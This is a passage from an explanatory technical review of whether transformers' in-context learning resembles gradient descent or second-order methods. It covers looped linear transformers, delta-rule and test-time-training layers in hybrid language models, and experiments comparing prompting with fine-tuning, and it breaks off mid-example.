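The last of these step sizes, 1.72, increases the error in some directions, but the other two layers reduce it there. With the loss averaged over demonstrations, a step of 1/λ removes all the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ, and a step of more than 2/λ increases it. For 20 demonstrations with five entries, the eigenvalues of the corrected inputs lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25, so a step of 1.72 increases the error in the directions with the largest eigenvalues. The three steps exactly remove the error at eigenvalues of 1.45, 2.33 and 0.58, which are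 spread over most of that range. The trained stack is therefore better described as three complementary steps than as one step repeated three times, and the error need not fall at every layer.

Ahn and colleagues then allowed the layers to change the inputs too. For isotropic inputs, the stationary point they found is GD++. In the corresponding experiment, the step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because each layer leaves the inputs better conditioned.

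Gatmiry and colleagues proved that training a looped model converges, at least when the inputs are isotropic and the weights that mix inputs into labels are fixed at zero. The loss is not convex, but they showed that its gradient stays large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so training cannot get stuck there. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* adds that the looped model can reach a very small loss with a number of loops that grows only logarithmically with the number of input entries.

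In experiments with ten-entry inputs, one layer looped L times did about as well as L separate layers. Gatmiry and colleagues found that models trained with only two or five loops kept improving when run for more. In contrast, the single layer that von Oswald and colleagues repeated had diverged until they shortened its steps. The number of loops in training probably explains the difference. If a step multiplies the error in some direction by −1.5, the squared error in that direction grows 2.25-fold after one loop but about 58-fold after five, so training with more loops strongly discourages steps that are too long.

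Looping also helps when the inputs change after training. In the earlier example of covariate shift, a single layer output 2.5 instead of 4 because its step removed only a quarter of the error in the first coefficient. Each repetition removes a quarter of the remaining error, so after ten loops the output is 3.89. Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the prompt's inputs to vary less than twice as much as the training inputs in every direction. Otherwise, the steps overshoot and the error grows.

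### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

A stack that reduces its error layer by layer could be running many algorithms other than gradient descent. The main rivals are second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. For squared error the curvature is given by C, and multiplying by its inverse solves the problem in one step. The iterative Newton method builds up an approximate inverse M by repeating

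M ← 2M − MCM

Each repetition squares the remaining error, I − MC. If M starts as a times the identity matrix, k repetitions lead to exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. In the running example with a = 0.25, the share of the error that remains in the slower direction is:

| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
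| 4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The convergence rate can therefore distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. On a logarithmic scale, the error of gradient descent falls along a straight line, while the error of Newton's method curves downwards. The two methods also respond differently to badly conditioned data. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) proves that the error of a looped linear transformer that performs gradient descent is at most proportional to exp(−T/(2κ)), where T is the number of loops and κ is the condition number. For κ = 100, this bound falls to 1% of its starting value after about 920 loops. The number of iterations Newton's method needs grows only with the logarithm of κ.

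Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, applied both tests to a 12-layer GPT-2-style softmax transformer. They trained it on prompts with up to 40 noise-free demonstrations of 20-entry inputs. For each layer, they retrained the readout, the linear map that turns the final token's vector into a prediction. They then looked for the number of steps after which each algorithm's errors were most similar to the layer's.

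Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, with some layers making as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then gave half the input directions 100 times the variance of the others, choosing the directions at random for each prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on isotropic inputs, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

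This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, at least in these models, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also matched the layers at a steady rate, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. Part of the progress at a middle layer may also come from its retrained readout, which can combine information that the model itself would combine only in later layers.

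Counting powers of C helps explain why attention can be so fast. Each additional step of plain gradient descent raises the highest power of C in the inner weights by one. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that linear attention multiplies three copies of its input, so each layer can triple the highest power. Given a matrix to invert, two layers can reach its ninth power. Two iterations of Newton's method reach the seventh power, and two of a third-order version reach the seventeenth. The predictions of their trained linear models fell between those of the two methods, which is consistent with this count.

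GD++ also triples the power, because it replaces C with C(I − γC)², and it can converge like a second-order method. The curve λ(1 − γλ)² is flat at its peak, so eigenvalues slightly to either side of the peak end up almost equal, and a good choice of γ at each layer roughly squares their relative spread. In the running example, γ = 0.2 followed by γ = 0.72 reduces the condition number from 6.9 to 1.8 and then to 1.02. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates, which they credit to later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues. The two groups' findings are therefore more compatible than the terms "gradient descent" and "Newton's method" suggest, since in both the trained models correct for curvature separately for each prompt.

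*Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners*, a 2024 paper by Vladymyrov and colleagues, makes the more general point that each layer of a linear transformer maintains the weights of an implicit linear regression model. Such models can therefore be expected to resemble regression algorithms, so it is more informative to study how quickly and under which conditions they converge.

Some results fit neither account well. Giannou and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four layers, although gradient descent and Newton's method would both have kept improving. They attribute this to the difficulty of training deep linear models. When they moved one entry of the query far outside its training range, the models' predictions stopped changing linearly with it, whereas the predictions of both algorithms would have remained linear at any distance. The match with Newton's method thus holds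 only for inputs like those in training.

Existence proofs do not show which algorithm a model uses. Giannou and colleagues construct a transformer that runs T Newton iterations in T + 3 layers, and Fu and colleagues construct one that runs k iterations in k + 8 layers. Newton's method needs more space in each token than gradient descent because the tokens must also store the unfinished inverse. Either method would fit easily in a large language model if the inner model is linear. Deeper inner models need many more layers. Wu, Su and colleagues, in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, construct a transformer that uses 2N + 4 layers for each gradient step on a network with N layers. At that rate, GPT-3's 96 layers would have room for nine steps on a three-layer network.

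### Greedy layer-wise gradient descent

All these accounts assume one inner model that every layer improves. In *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead propose that in-context learning in language models resembles greedy layer-wise training, which updates the first layer of a network, freezes it, and then trains the second layer on the first one's outputs. Similarly, when a language model processes its demonstrations, the implicit update in the first layer takes effect before the second layer computes its keys and values, and no error signals come back from later layers (the property that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality).

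In this picture, each of the 96 layers has its own inner model, which takes a single step on its own training data, rather than all 96 layers taking successive steps on one problem. This fits language models better, because their layers have different weights and the token representations change in every layer. It is also a weaker claim, because nothing requires the second inner model to work on the errors of the first.

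Chen and colleagues prove that a single layer of linearized attention is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset, and they extend their theory to models with a causal mask. The proof is general because it assumes nothing about the model's parameters, but the equivalence therefore holds even for random weights, which weakens it as an explanation. For several layers, they say only that in-context learning "resembles" a greedy layer-wise algorithm. Treating this resemblance as evidence would again require fixing the loss in advance, this time for every layer.

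### Do language models reduce their errors layer by layer?

There seems to be little direct evidence on this question for pretrained language models. Fu and colleagues mention earlier studies in which a language model's predictions improve from layer to layer, and consider this consistent with their results. But many processes would produce this improvement.

One of them is gradual task recognition. Suppose a model was trained on only two rules, (2, 1) and (0, 1), which give 4 and 2 on the query (1, 2). It averages the two answers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each rule. If the probability of the first rule rises from 0.375 to 0.84 to 1 over three layers, the model outputs 2.75, 3.69 and 4.00. These are the same three numbers as for gradient descent, although the model has only selected a rule it learned in training.

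Testing a model on a new rule can distinguish the two explanations. If the demonstrations follow the rule (3, −1), the correct answer to the query is 1. Gradient descent approaches this answer given enough steps, while the recognizer's output stays between 2 and 4. Every prompt given to the regression models contains a new random rule, so they already pass this kind of test. For language models, arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" provide a weaker version of the test. The models pass it, but so would a lookup that copies the label of the most similar demonstration.

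Deeper layers may also simply provide better features. A middle layer may represent the sentiment of a film review more clearly than an early one, so a readout trained on it would be more accurate even without any demonstrations. This kind of refinement is common in deep networks. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jastrzebski and colleagues, in which the hidden vectors of deep networks with residual connections changed from layer to layer roughly as gradient descent would change them. Those networks had no demonstrations to learn from. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* disputes a similar idea, that GPT improves its activations (the vectors inside the network) by gradient descent at each layer. This could be true even if GPT never fitted an inner model to its demonstrations.

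However, stacked layers do not always refine a prediction. When Fu and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same regression prompts, the models' predictions did not improve from layer to layer. A basic control for a language model would be to measure the same curve with and without demonstrations. Only the difference between the two curves can come from in-context learning, and even that difference would not be enough to identify which algorithm the model uses.

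The demonstration tokens offer a better test. If the layers pass on errors, the values at these tokens should shrink from layer to layer as the fit improves. A lookup needs the labels themselves, so it gives no reason to expect this shrinkage. Gao and Gao's finding that the values in the upper layers carry the label's identity fits a lookup better. But they swapped all the labels in a prompt, which would also reverse the errors, so the result does not exclude small remaining errors in those layers. Deciding between the two would require comparing the size of the values across layers.

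## Models built so that attention is a learning rule

Dai and colleagues had to drop the softmax to find a weight update in a language model. Some architectures are built without a softmax. Each of their layers stores a matrix, updates it by a fixed rule as each token arrives, and multiplies the query by it. Designers often derive the rule from a loss, so the loss that the update reduces is known. Several large open models of 2025 and 2026 use this kind of layer for about three quarters of their layers.

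### Fast-weight programmers

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced fast-weight programmers in the early 1990s. In these models, a slow network with ordinary trained weights reads a sequence and outputs two vectors at each step. Their outer product is added to the weights of a second, fast network, and these weights serve as a short-term memory. Others had already proposed weights that change quickly, but according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no earlier network learned by gradient descent how to compute the changes.

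If the two vectors are a value and a key, the update is

W ← W + vkᵀ

which is the running total of causal linear attention. The original version also allowed a nonlinear function of the total and applied W to the input itself instead of a separate query vector. Otherwise the two designs match, and the slow weights are the matrices that produce keys, values and queries.

Irie and colleagues credit Ba and colleagues (2016) with showing this equivalence for attention without normalization. Katharopoulos and colleagues kept the normalization, so they need a second running total, z, which sums the keys, and they divide Wq by z·q to get the output. In the running example, without their feature function, z is (2, 1) and the output is 11/4 = 2.75.

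A model with linear attention can store W in memory and update it with every token it generates, so the update is explicit rather than implicit in the sense Dherin and colleagues define.

### Correcting the memory instead of adding to it

Schlag and colleagues point out that a purely additive memory has limited capacity. At most d keys with d entries can be mutually orthogonal, and pairs whose keys are not orthogonal interfere with each other. In the running example, this interference makes the weights (5, 3) return 5 instead of 2 for the first key.

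Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced the addition with the delta rule, in a design now called DeltaNet:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The model computes the write strength β, which lies between 0 and 1, from each token. As *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes, the slow network now takes the current fast weights into account when it generates an update. With a write strength of 1 for the first demonstration and 0.5 for the second, the model fits each demonstration exactly as it arrives, so the running example again ends with weights (2.5, 0.5) and outputs 3.5. A strength of 1 for the second demonstration would overshoot because that demonstration's key has a squared length of 2. The weights would become (3, 1) and predict 4 instead of 3. Many later versions avoid this by scaling every key to length 1.

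DeltaNet can only overwrite what it has stored under keys similar to the current one. Gated DeltaNet, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), first shrinks the whole matrix by a factor α that also depends on the token:

W ← αW(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

This update is weight decay followed by a gradient step on the squared error. The decay lets a model clear its memory, for instance when a new document begins. With α = 0.9 and the same write strengths, the first demonstration's weights shrink to (1.8, 0) before the second arrives. The error is then 1.2 instead of 1, so the weights become (2.4, 0.6) and the output is 3.6.

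Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each entry of the key its own decay factor. *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which describes the conversion of a small Qwen model to KDA, states the rule as

W ← W Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where Diag(α) is a matrix with the decay factors on its diagonal. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, which share the single strength β in the delta rule.

### Layers that run a training loop

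Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, started from the learning side. In their test-time-training (TTT) layers, the memory is an inner model f, which can be a linear map or a small neural network, and each token provides a training example. With W as the weights of f, the update is

W ← W − η · (gradient of |f(k) − v|²)

The layer then outputs f(q). Ordinary training, called the outer loop, sets the matrices that produce k, v and q, and so determines the task on which the inner loop trains f.

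They prove that one version of this layer is exactly linear attention. In this version, f is linear, W starts at zero, and every gradient is computed at these initial weights. The prediction for each token is then 0, so the token's gradient is −2vkᵀ. The 2 appears because their loss lacks the usual ½, and a learning rate of ½ cancels it. The weights are then the running sum of vkᵀ used in linear attention. In an experiment with a 125-million-parameter model, the two implementations had the same perplexity, 15.23.

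Sun and colleagues then changed this version step by step:

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, written as a TTT layer | 15.23 |
| Trainable initial weights | 15.27 |
| Normalization and a residual connection inside f | 14.05 |
| New gradients after every 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| Learning rate that depends on the token | 11.99 |
| A different surrounding architecture | 11.09 |

The largest gain came from computing new gradients after every 16 tokens instead of computing the gradients for all 2,048 tokens at the initial weights. From the second group onwards, the errors depend on what the inner model has already learned. With groups of one token and a plain linear f, the layer would follow the delta rule.

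Within each group, all gradients still use the same weights, so the dual form applies. Sun and colleagues use it to compute the outputs as attention over the 16 tokens, without building a gradient matrix for each token, which made training more than five times faster on their hardware. They also tried a two-layer network as the inner model. For the same amount of computation, it did worse than the linear model on short texts and better on long ones.

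### Solving the regression at every token

A gradient step usually leaves some error. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, instead compute the weights that minimize the squared error on all tokens so far, plus a penalty on large weights. Their Mesa layer keeps two running totals:

G ← γG + βvkᵀ

H ← γH + βkkᵀ

It outputs G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where the fixed matrix Λ sets the penalty, and it uses a decay factor γ. In the running example, without decay and with β = 1, G is (5, 3) and H has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). As the penalty approaches zero, the output approaches 4, the correct answer. With 0.1 on the diagonal of Λ, the output is 3.89.

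The Mesa layer is built to transform each query q into (H + Λ)⁻¹q, which it computes with an iterative method called conjugate gradients. With no iterations, it leaves q unchanged and reduces to gated linear attention, which is linear attention with decay and a write strength. Von Oswald's group had earlier found evidence that stacks of attention layers learn to transform queries in a similar way.

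Von Oswald and colleagues compared several layer designs in models that were otherwise identical, each with a billion weights and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The recall tests require the model to retrieve information from a passage in the prompt, and the word puzzles require it to unscramble words after 100 demonstrations.

| Layer | Inner loss | Method | Recall | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
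| Gated linear attention | Inner product, with decay | One step per token | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| DeltaNet | Squared error | One step per token | 40.5% | 7.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error, with decay | One step per token | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| Mesa | Squared error on all tokens, with decay | Solved at each token | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Softmax attention | – | – | 52.3% | 7.0% |

The word-puzzle scores rise as the inner learner improves. Models with 400 million weights show the same order, though Gated DeltaNet and Mesa nearly tie at that size. We would expect this pattern if the inner regression helped the models learn from demonstrations. But the scores are low and the differences small, and recall doesn't follow the same order. Softmax attention, which keeps every key and value, leads by more than ten points on recall. It also beat Mesa on translation with 50 demonstrations in the smaller models,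 scoring 5.9 against 3.8 on a standard measure.

Many common benchmarks can't reveal such differences. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, a transformer whose attention reached only four tokens back averaged 49.6%, compared with 51.6% for the full transformer.

### Which large models use these layers

Developers use such layers mainly to save memory. Softmax attention has to store keys and values for the whole text, whereas W stays the same size. But a matrix of fixed size cannot reproduce every earlier token exactly, so developers usually combine these layers with softmax attention layers.

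Alibaba's Qwen3-Next alternates between Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention (vLLM, September 2025), with three Gated DeltaNet blocks followed by one softmax block (Raschka, *hybrid attention*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* uses the same ratio for KDA and reports better results than full softmax attention after training on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Both companies kept the approach in later models. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the Qwen models from 3.5 through 3.8 all combine Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention. Moonshot AI announced a 2.8-trillion-weight model built on KDA in *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives layer counts from the released configuration files of two Kimi models, and Raschka gives the layer counts for K3.1 Pro in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

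| Model | Layers with a delta rule | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion weights | 20 of 27, KDA | 7 of 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 of 93, KDA | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 of 93, KDA | 24 of 93, sparse |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 in 4, Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, sparse after a later stage of training |

Sparse softmax attention covers only selected earlier tokens. Another kind of hybrid replaces full softmax layers with ones that attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this keeps memory use constant however long the text is.

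*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compared full softmax attention with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid in models with 25 billion weights, trained on 480 billion tokens. Across nine benchmarks, full softmax attention averaged 49.9% and the hybrid averaged 53.8%. A hybrid that used 128-token attention windows instead of Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.2%, so about a third of the gain appeared without any delta rule. The Qwen Team warn that the comparison does not isolate which component caused each improvement.

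### Does the inner model learn the task?

For DeltaNet and its relatives, most of the premises behind Dai and colleagues' argument hold by design. The layer has no softmax, it stores the matrix, and each update includes a gradient step on a squared error that the layer computes. The values don't have to be error signals, because the layer subtracts its prediction from them.

Fitting these keys and values may not amount to learning the task in the prompt. A DeltaNet layer with random key and value matrices would still follow the delta rule. Sun and colleagues report that the inner loss falls as their models process a text, but this alone is weak evidence that the models are learning the task. The key and the value come from the same token's vector, so an inner model could probably learn to predict one from the other even if the matrices were random.

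Labelled prompts again pose a difficulty because an input and its label are in different tokens. Many of these architectures help by mixing each token with a few preceding ones before the update. The converted Qwen model in *Stuck on "A"* mixes four tokens at a time. In a prompt that alternates between single-token inputs and labels, the key at a label token could then come from the input just before it. The write strength could also stay near zero at input tokens, which would prevent false pairs between a label and the next input. If the input is a long film review, though, earlier layers would still have to gather its content near the label.

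Liu and colleagues argue that TTT layers are better understood as linear attention than as learners. They prove that if the inner model's final layer is linear and has no added constant, the TTT layer's output is

φ(q)(W₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀgᵢ)

in their row-vector notation. Here φ stands for the inner model's hidden features after the latest update, φᵢ for the features when token i arrived, and gᵢ for the error signal on that token. But this is the dual form of the inner model's final layer. It holds equally for the digit classifier that Irie and colleagues trained, which certainly learned to recognize digits. The theorem therefore cannot show that a layer does not learn, and the case depends on their experiments.

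They also replaced the queries with keys, in addition to reversing the sign of the inner steps. Perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.18 in a language model, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 79.2% in an image classifier. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a query looks up a stored value. They are easier to reconcile with the view that the layer learns, since the simplest layer Sun and colleagues describe also has no separate query and applies the inner model to the current token.

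They also simplified the language model's TTT layers one step at a time. Updating only the inner model's final layer improved perplexity to 15.93. Perplexity was still 15.97 with a single linear layer, a constant learning rate and no momentum. The last step removed an operation that evens out the size of each update across directions, which left standard linear attention and raised perplexity to 16.80. The original design was only slightly better than linear attention, which processed tokens about twenty times faster.

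This is good evidence that much of the inner training machinery in these designs is unnecessary. But both designs use an inner-product loss, so even with the full machinery, the error signals at the inner model's output don't depend on its current predictions. The results therefore provide little evidence about layers that correct errors. For those layers, Sun and colleagues found a gain from more frequent gradients, which suggests that the machinery helps. However, correcting errors also keeps stored pairs from interfering with each other, which would help a simple lookup table as much as a learner.

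MesaNet provides some evidence that solving the inner problem matters. When von Oswald and colleagues cut the number of solver iterations below the 30 used in training, predictions got worse, especially late in a text. Stopping once the solution was accurate enough matched the original performance with about nine iterations on average. Some of the harm from cutting iterations could come from the mismatch with training, which is also Liu and colleagues' explanation for why extra inner steps made their models worse. In each layer, one or two heads had an inner problem that became harder to solve as the text grew, and these heads often discarded almost no earlier information. So if a MesaNet fits one model to all the demonstrations in a long prompt, a few heads probably do most of the fitting.

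In hybrid models, the softmax layers may still do the final retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear attention builds the query and softmax attention then does the lookup, in models with either Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2, a related design with decay but no error correction. In larger models, several blocks help build the query. If few-shot prompts work the same way, the layers with an explicit learning rule help determine which demonstration is used, but the label is retrieved by softmax attention, for which the identity with gradient descent is only approximate.

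## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning in pretrained language models

Ordinary pretrained transformers have no learning rule deliberately built in, so researchers have looked for one by comparing prompting with fine-tuning. They put demonstrations in a model's prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations, and check how similar the prompted model is to the fine-tuned copy.

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning mostly tests the claim by Dai and colleagues that prompting resembles gradient descent on the language model itself. If they are right, the prompted model and the fine-tuned copy should give similar answers and have similar internal states. Von Oswald and colleagues instead mean gradient descent on a small inner model, which implies little about the fine-tuned copy. A transformer could fit the rule (2, 1) to the running example by perfect gradient descent on an inner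 model, yet give a different answer after its stored weights were fine-tuned on the same two demonstrations.

### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. SST2, SST5 and MR contain sentences from film reviews, Subj contains sentences labelled as subjective or objective, AGNews contains news labelled by topic, and CB contains texts paired with statements, labelled by whether the text implies the statement. Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. For fine-tuning, they made one pass through the same demonstrations with stochastic gradient descent and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They chose the best of seven random seeds for drawing demonstrations and the best of 36 learning rates by accuracy on the validation examples.

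Their measure of agreement between answers starts from the examples that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong without demonstrations. Recall is the share of these that the prompted model also gets right. The smaller model had these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy without examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
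| SST5 | 39.3% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| MR | 65.9% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| Subj | 72.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| AGNews | 46.3% | 65.3% | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| CB | 37.5% | 55.4% | 57.1% | 87.5% |

Recall averaged 85.56% for the smaller model and 89.39% for the larger one, and Dai and colleagues conclude that prompting covers most of the correct behavior of fine-tuning. But a program that always gave the correct answer would have a recall of 100%, however it worked, so recall should be compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is the share of all zero-shot errors that prompting corrects. The paper does not report this share, though the accuracies imply that on SST2 it is at least 75% and could be higher than the recall of 91.8%.

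Recall also excludes the examples that only prompting gets right. SST2 must have at least 164 of these among its 872 validation examples, because prompting is right much more often than fine-tuning.

Recall is well above prompting's overall accuracy on SST5 and CB, which looks better for the theory, but fine-tuning the smaller model on SST5 raised the number of correct answers only from 433 to 435 out of 1,101, and CB has just 56 examples. Examples that a slight change to the model corrects are probably easy ones that most methods would get right.

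The other three measures compare what happens inside the models, always at the last token of the query:

- Attention outputs. In each layer, subtract the original model's attention output from the prompted model's, do the same for the fine-tuned model, and take the cosine similarity of the two changes. The averages were 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.
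- Attention maps. Take the attention scores that the last token gives to the query's own tokens, before the softmax, and compute their cosine similarity between the prompted and the fine-tuned model. The averages were 0.442 and 0.434. Comparing the prompted model with the original model gave 0.338 and 0.355.
- Attention to training tokens. Rank the demonstration tokens by how much attention the prompted model gives them, rank them again by a similar score from fine-tuning, and compute the Kendall correlation of the rankings. The averages were 0.193 and 0.214, compared with about zero for random weights.

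These similarities are positive but small. At a cosine similarity of 0.2, only 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the direction of the other. Some overlap is likely for any two methods that make the correct label more probable. A Kendall correlation of 0.2 means the two rankings agree on the order of 60% of token pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The score from fine-tuning is the dot product of the test token's query vector with query vectors recorded at the training tokens. Both rankings therefore reflect how similar the test token is to the same training tokens, and they might correlate even with a learning rate of zero.

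### Momentum attention

The dual form also suggested a change to the architecture. In gradient descent with momentum, each step repeats a fraction of the previous one. By analogy, Dai and colleagues added a decaying sum of earlier values to the attention output at position t:

output = attention + Σᵢ μᵗ⁻ⁱ vᵢ

Here μ lies between 0 and 1. They trained two models with 350 million weights from scratch, one with this term and one without. With the term, perplexity on texts of 1,024 tokens fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and average accuracy on six few-shot tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take these gains as further support for their account.

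But this term differs from what momentum would add, because it contains no keys and no query vector and so adds the same amount whatever the query is. It also gives more weight to the latest tokens, whereas momentum gives more weight to early examples, whose updates have had more steps in which to repeat. In the running example with μ = 0.5 and the query in third position, the term is 0.25·2 + 0.5·3 = 2. Linear attention then gives 13 on the query (1, 2) and 2 on a query of zeros. Taking a step on each demonstration in turn, with real momentum and the inner-product loss, multiplies the first update by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives 12 and 0 on the same queries.

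Dai and colleagues mention that the term strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which earlier work had found helpful in language modeling. This would explain the gains without gradient descent, so the gains are weak evidence for the theory.

### Random changes and untrained networks

To compare attention outputs, Dai and colleagues scaled each output vector to a standard length and only then subtracted. Deutch and colleagues showed that this can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), prompting adds (0, 1.73, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). The two changes are orthogonal, so their similarity should be zero. But both new vectors have length 2, and scaling them to length 1 gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting the original output leaves

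(−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87)

with a cosine similarity of 0.25. The shared −0.5 comes entirely from the scaling. Random changes in a space with many dimensions are almost orthogonal, so random changes of this size would also score about 0.25, which is more than either of the averages that Dai and colleagues report.

The effect depends on the size of the changes. If each added vector is only as long as the original output, the score is 0.15, and for very small changes it is close to zero. The calculation therefore doesn't show that all of the reported similarity is spurious. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.3-billion-weight model, removing the scaling reduced the average similarity by nearly half, from 0.187 to 0.102.

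They also corrected the comparison of attention maps. The original measure compares the full maps, so the part that both models inherit from the pretrained model can dominate the result. The corrected measure subtracts the pretrained model's map from each and compares only the changes.

Deutch and colleagues then applied the corrected measures to untrained networks and to networks that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors for each token) and normalization layers. Untrained networks do not learn from their prompts, so any similarity they show between prompting and fine-tuning cannot come from in-context learning.

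| Measure and network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention maps, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention maps, trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
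| Attention maps, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained network scores at least as high as the trained one on every dataset except CB. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from something other than learning, perhaps from both procedures using the same demonstration texts. The result is less clear for attention maps, where the trained network scores higher on three datasets, by a wide margin on SST5. The statement by Deutch and colleagues that untrained models do at least as well is therefore too broad.

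These results remove most of the experimental support for gradient descent on the model itself. They don't affect the evidence for inner models in small regression transformers, which comes from different measurements.

### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also describe a structural difference that remains whichever measure is used. When a 24-layer model reads a prompt, the third layer's output depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the third layer's weight change depends on error signals passed back through all the layers above it. They call the restriction on prompting "layer causality". It rules out an exact match with ordinary backpropagation through the model, at least if each layer's implicit update must match that layer's own fine-tuning update. An inner model usually avoids this problem because the gradient for a linear rule has a simple formula that needs only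 the inputs and the current errors.

They then designed a kind of fine-tuning that respects the restriction. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Convert the layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, with the normalization and output matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss of this early prediction.
3. Update only this layer's weights, without passing any gradient to other layers.

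The program does this for one token at a time. The method resembles the greedy layer-wise account of Chen and colleagues, but here the updates are real and the loss is explicit. Averaged over the six datasets, its similarity to prompting was:

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Changes in attention maps | 0.267 | 0.336 |
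| Attention maps, uncorrected | 0.435 | 0.283 |

Both corrected measures improved on average but fell on AGNews. Deutch and colleagues are cautious about the improvement because the scores are still low and the layer-causal method produces much larger gradients, which could raise similarity for reasons unrelated to layer causality. They also reused the learning rates chosen for ordinary fine-tuning. The larger gradients would explain the drop in the uncorrected measure, since they move the attention maps further from the original ones.

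Layer-causal and ordinary fine-tuning change the model in directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets, which suggests that the layer-causal version is not just an approximation to the ordinary one. The earlier table used ordinary fine-tuning for the untrained networks, so a fair control would apply the layer-causal version to them as well.

### Two hypotheses and the missing zeros

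Shen and colleagues state their distinction between possible weights and pretrained weights as two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that, for any weights that result from ordinary pretraining and any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on all or part of the model. Hypothesis 2 is only that, for a given task, there are some weights with which the two are equivalent. Shen and colleagues count the constructions and small trained models of von Oswald and colleagues as support for Hypothesis 2 alone.

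Hypothesis 1 is so strong that a single exception would refute it. Shen and colleagues concede that a reasonable version might restrict the tasks or the number of demonstrations.

One objection from Shen and colleagues is that the matrices constructed by von Oswald and colleagues contain far more zeros than those of a trained language model. The constructed key and query matrices copy the input part of a token and erase the label part. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero, as would about 75% of the entries in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA-7B and found much lower shares.

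This objection fails because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. For tokens with two input entries and a label, the constructed key matrix is the one on the left:

```
 1   0   0             2/3   −1/3   −1/3
 0   1   0            −1/3    2/3   −1/3
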